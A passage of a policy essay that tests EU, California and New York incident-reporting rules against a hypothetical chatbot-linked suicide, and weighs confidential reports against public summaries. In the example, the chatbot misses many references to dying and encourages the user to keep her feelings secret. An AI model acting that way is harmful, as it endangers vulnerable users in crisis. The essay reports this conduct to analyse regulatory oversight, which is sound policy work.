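The example of the imaginary user of version 4.2 can show where each definition excludes a death. Suppose that the European rules on high-risk systems are already in force, and that her chatbot's maker had trained a model large enough for all these laws to apply. Suppose also that she lived in France when we apply the European definitions, and in California when we apply the others.

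| Law | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU: high-risk systems | Did a person die? | Yes |
| | Did the system malfunction? | Yes; the crisis message stopped appearing |
| | Does the company suspect a causal link? | Arguable, but probably yes |
| | Is the chatbot a high-risk system? | No, so no report |
| EU: general-purpose models | Did a person die? | Yes |
| | Does the company reasonably suspect that its model played a part? | Arguable, but probably yes, so it must report |
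| California SB 53 | Did someone steal or alter the weights? | No |
| | Did a catastrophic risk materialise? | No; one death, and none of the listed dangers |
| | Did the company lose control of the model? | Probably not |
| | Did the model deceive the company? | No, so no report |
| California SB 243 | Did the chatbot refer her to a crisis service? | Yes, seven times in her longest conversation |

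Causation is the hardest of the European tests. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a malfunction as causal if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The imaginary company said it didn't know whether the chatbot's replies had affected the user's decision, so it couldn't say that this test was met.

But the company only has to suspect a link. Its log shows that the chatbot missed 40 references to dying and encouraged the user to keep her feelings secret, and her sister has said that the chatbot contributed. The draft also covers indirect causes, such as an AI system that wrongly rates a patient as low risk so that a doctor misses an illness. A filter that fails to detect a user in danger is a similar failure.

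The draft excludes incidents caused by "wrong, unexpected use". That exclusion wouldn't help the imaginary company, because it's easy to foresee that users will tell a chatbot about a low mood. A company might try the argument in a case like Luca Walker's, because he said his questions were for research. The argument would be weak, since users have made such excuses to chatbots for years and the draft covers misuse that a company could reasonably foresee. The guidance is also of limited use here because it expressly leaves out general-purpose models, and Latvijas Banka still listed it as a draft after the July 2026 changes.

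The company heard from the sister on 2 April, so its first report to the AI Office would be due by 12 April. If the AI Office accepted that version 4.3 had resolved the incident on 9 May, the final report would be due by 8 July, 97 days after the company learned of the death. During that time, any other developers with the same fault would not hear about it from the AI Office.

Under California's SB 243, the company would add the seven crisis messages to its yearly total. That total would not show that the user died or that no message appeared for three hours, so the seven messages would look like successes.

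### What incident databases can collect

Two public collections partly make up for the missing reports. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, invites anyone to submit published material about harm linked to AI. Its basic entry gives a title, a date, a short description, the alleged developer, deployer and victims, and links to the material. The entry has no set field for the model version, the length of the conversation or the filter's reactions.

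The database can include only published facts. Its entry on Adam Raine includes OpenAI's full November 2025 post about the case, but the post doesn't name the model or describe a failure. A researcher would have to look for those details in the family's complaint.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news coverage. The monitor would probably have missed Luca Walker's case if no journalist had attended the inquest.

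In 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, covering details such as the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. Governments can use it to design their own forms, but it doesn't require companies to fill them in. The OECD's definition of a serious incident includes a death that an AI system led to "directly or indirectly", and isn't limited to high-risk systems, so the imaginary death could count. The European Commission says it wants its own reporting to match the framework where possible, which could eventually let regulators share comparable records.

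For now, both collections mostly reflect what journalists, families and lawyers have made public. Sophie Rottenberg's death became widely known because a friend found the conversations and her mother wrote about them. Counting entries by country or company would partly measure where reporters were working and whom lawyers were suing.

### The case for confidential reports, and against them

People who favour confidential reporting argue that a company will tell a regulator more if plaintiffs, competitors and journalists can't read its reports. A full report on a user's death might contain private messages, the wording that defeated a safeguard and doubts employees had raised. A company that expected to see all this in the news would have a strong reason to write as little as the law allowed.

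Aviation provides some of the best evidence for this view. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The aviation regulator generally won't use the reports to punish pilots, and it receives far more information about small errors than it could through inspections.

But the same system shows why information has to reach outsiders. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA. NASA therefore removes the names from the reports it receives and publishes many of them in a database that anyone can search.

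Pilots report to NASA voluntarily, so they need a reason to come forward, while a chatbot company subject to a reporting law has to file regardless of the terms. NASA can also keep one pilot anonymous among many thousands, but so few companies make leading chatbots that readers could often guess which one a report concerned.

California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Lawmakers may see them, but according to CalMatters (2025), their copies may have trade secrets removed. Confidentiality makes sense for a report that contains a root cause analysis, but SB 53 requires only a short statement. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that it is unclear what consequences the reports will have once the state receives them.

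The yearly summaries may not help other developers much either, because California and New York must anonymize and combine the incidents and leave out anything that would reveal trade secrets. If a state received only three reports in a year, officials might have to remove nearly everything another developer could use.

The EU's confidentiality is easier to defend because the AI Office receives much more information. But outsiders are more likely to learn of a company that breaks the rules than of one that follows them, because the July 2026 changes require the AI Office to name any company it penalises over a chatbot built on that company's own model. A company that reported a death on time and fixed the fault might never be publicly named.

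When reports are confidential, the public also has to rely on the regulator to notice patterns. The AI Office could miss a pattern in chatbot deaths, and no one outside the office could point it out, as with the FDA's hidden reports on surgical staplers.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) says that sharing incident information, like several other design choices, may suit some reporting systems better than others. For deaths linked to chatbots, a system can share some details and protect the rest, because the details that need protection are mostly not the ones other developers need.

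### A full report and a public summary

Under a two-part design, the company would send the regulator a full confidential report and publish a short summary. The European code provides a good form for the confidential report. The summary could use that form's entries on the model, the company's response and the cause, and leave out the victim, the exact messages and any method of getting past a safeguard. For the imaginary death, two sentences would be enough to warn other developers: "Version 4.2's filter read only the latest 20 messages, so crisis messages could stop while a user was still in danger. Version 4.3 reads the whole conversation."

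The company would probably write the summary, and it could describe a serious failure as a "safety improvement". The regulator should therefore compare the draft with the full report before publication and have the power to correct it, much as European regulators see most field safety notices before users do. The regulator would need staff who understand the technology, and if it were busy, it might approve whatever it received.

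If the summary were due with the final report, a company could delay it by leaving the incident unresolved, since the code's 60-day period doesn't start until the company has taken corrective measures. It would be better to require a first summary soon after the initial report, even if the company could state only which version was involved and that the cause was unknown. The company could update the summary as it learned more.

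Some companies might tell the regulator less if they knew a summary would follow, but the European Union's AI Office doesn't have to rely on their goodwill. It can inspect the companies it supervises, order access to their AI systems, make them keep documents and fine those that give misleading answers. SB 53's reporting section gives California's emergency office no comparable powers, so that office would depend much more on what companies chose to write.

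A summary might also identify the person who died, especially if the case had already been in the news. The regulator could let the company leave out the date of death and combine several cases with the same fault. It shouldn't let the company withhold the fault itself on privacy grounds, because a description of a filter reveals nothing about the user.

New York could try part of this design without a new law. Its AI office can write rules with "additional reporting or publication requirements", which may cover information released after a critical safety incident. But a single suicide linked to a chatbot almost certainly isn't such an incident, so the legislature would have to change the definition before those rules could apply to one.
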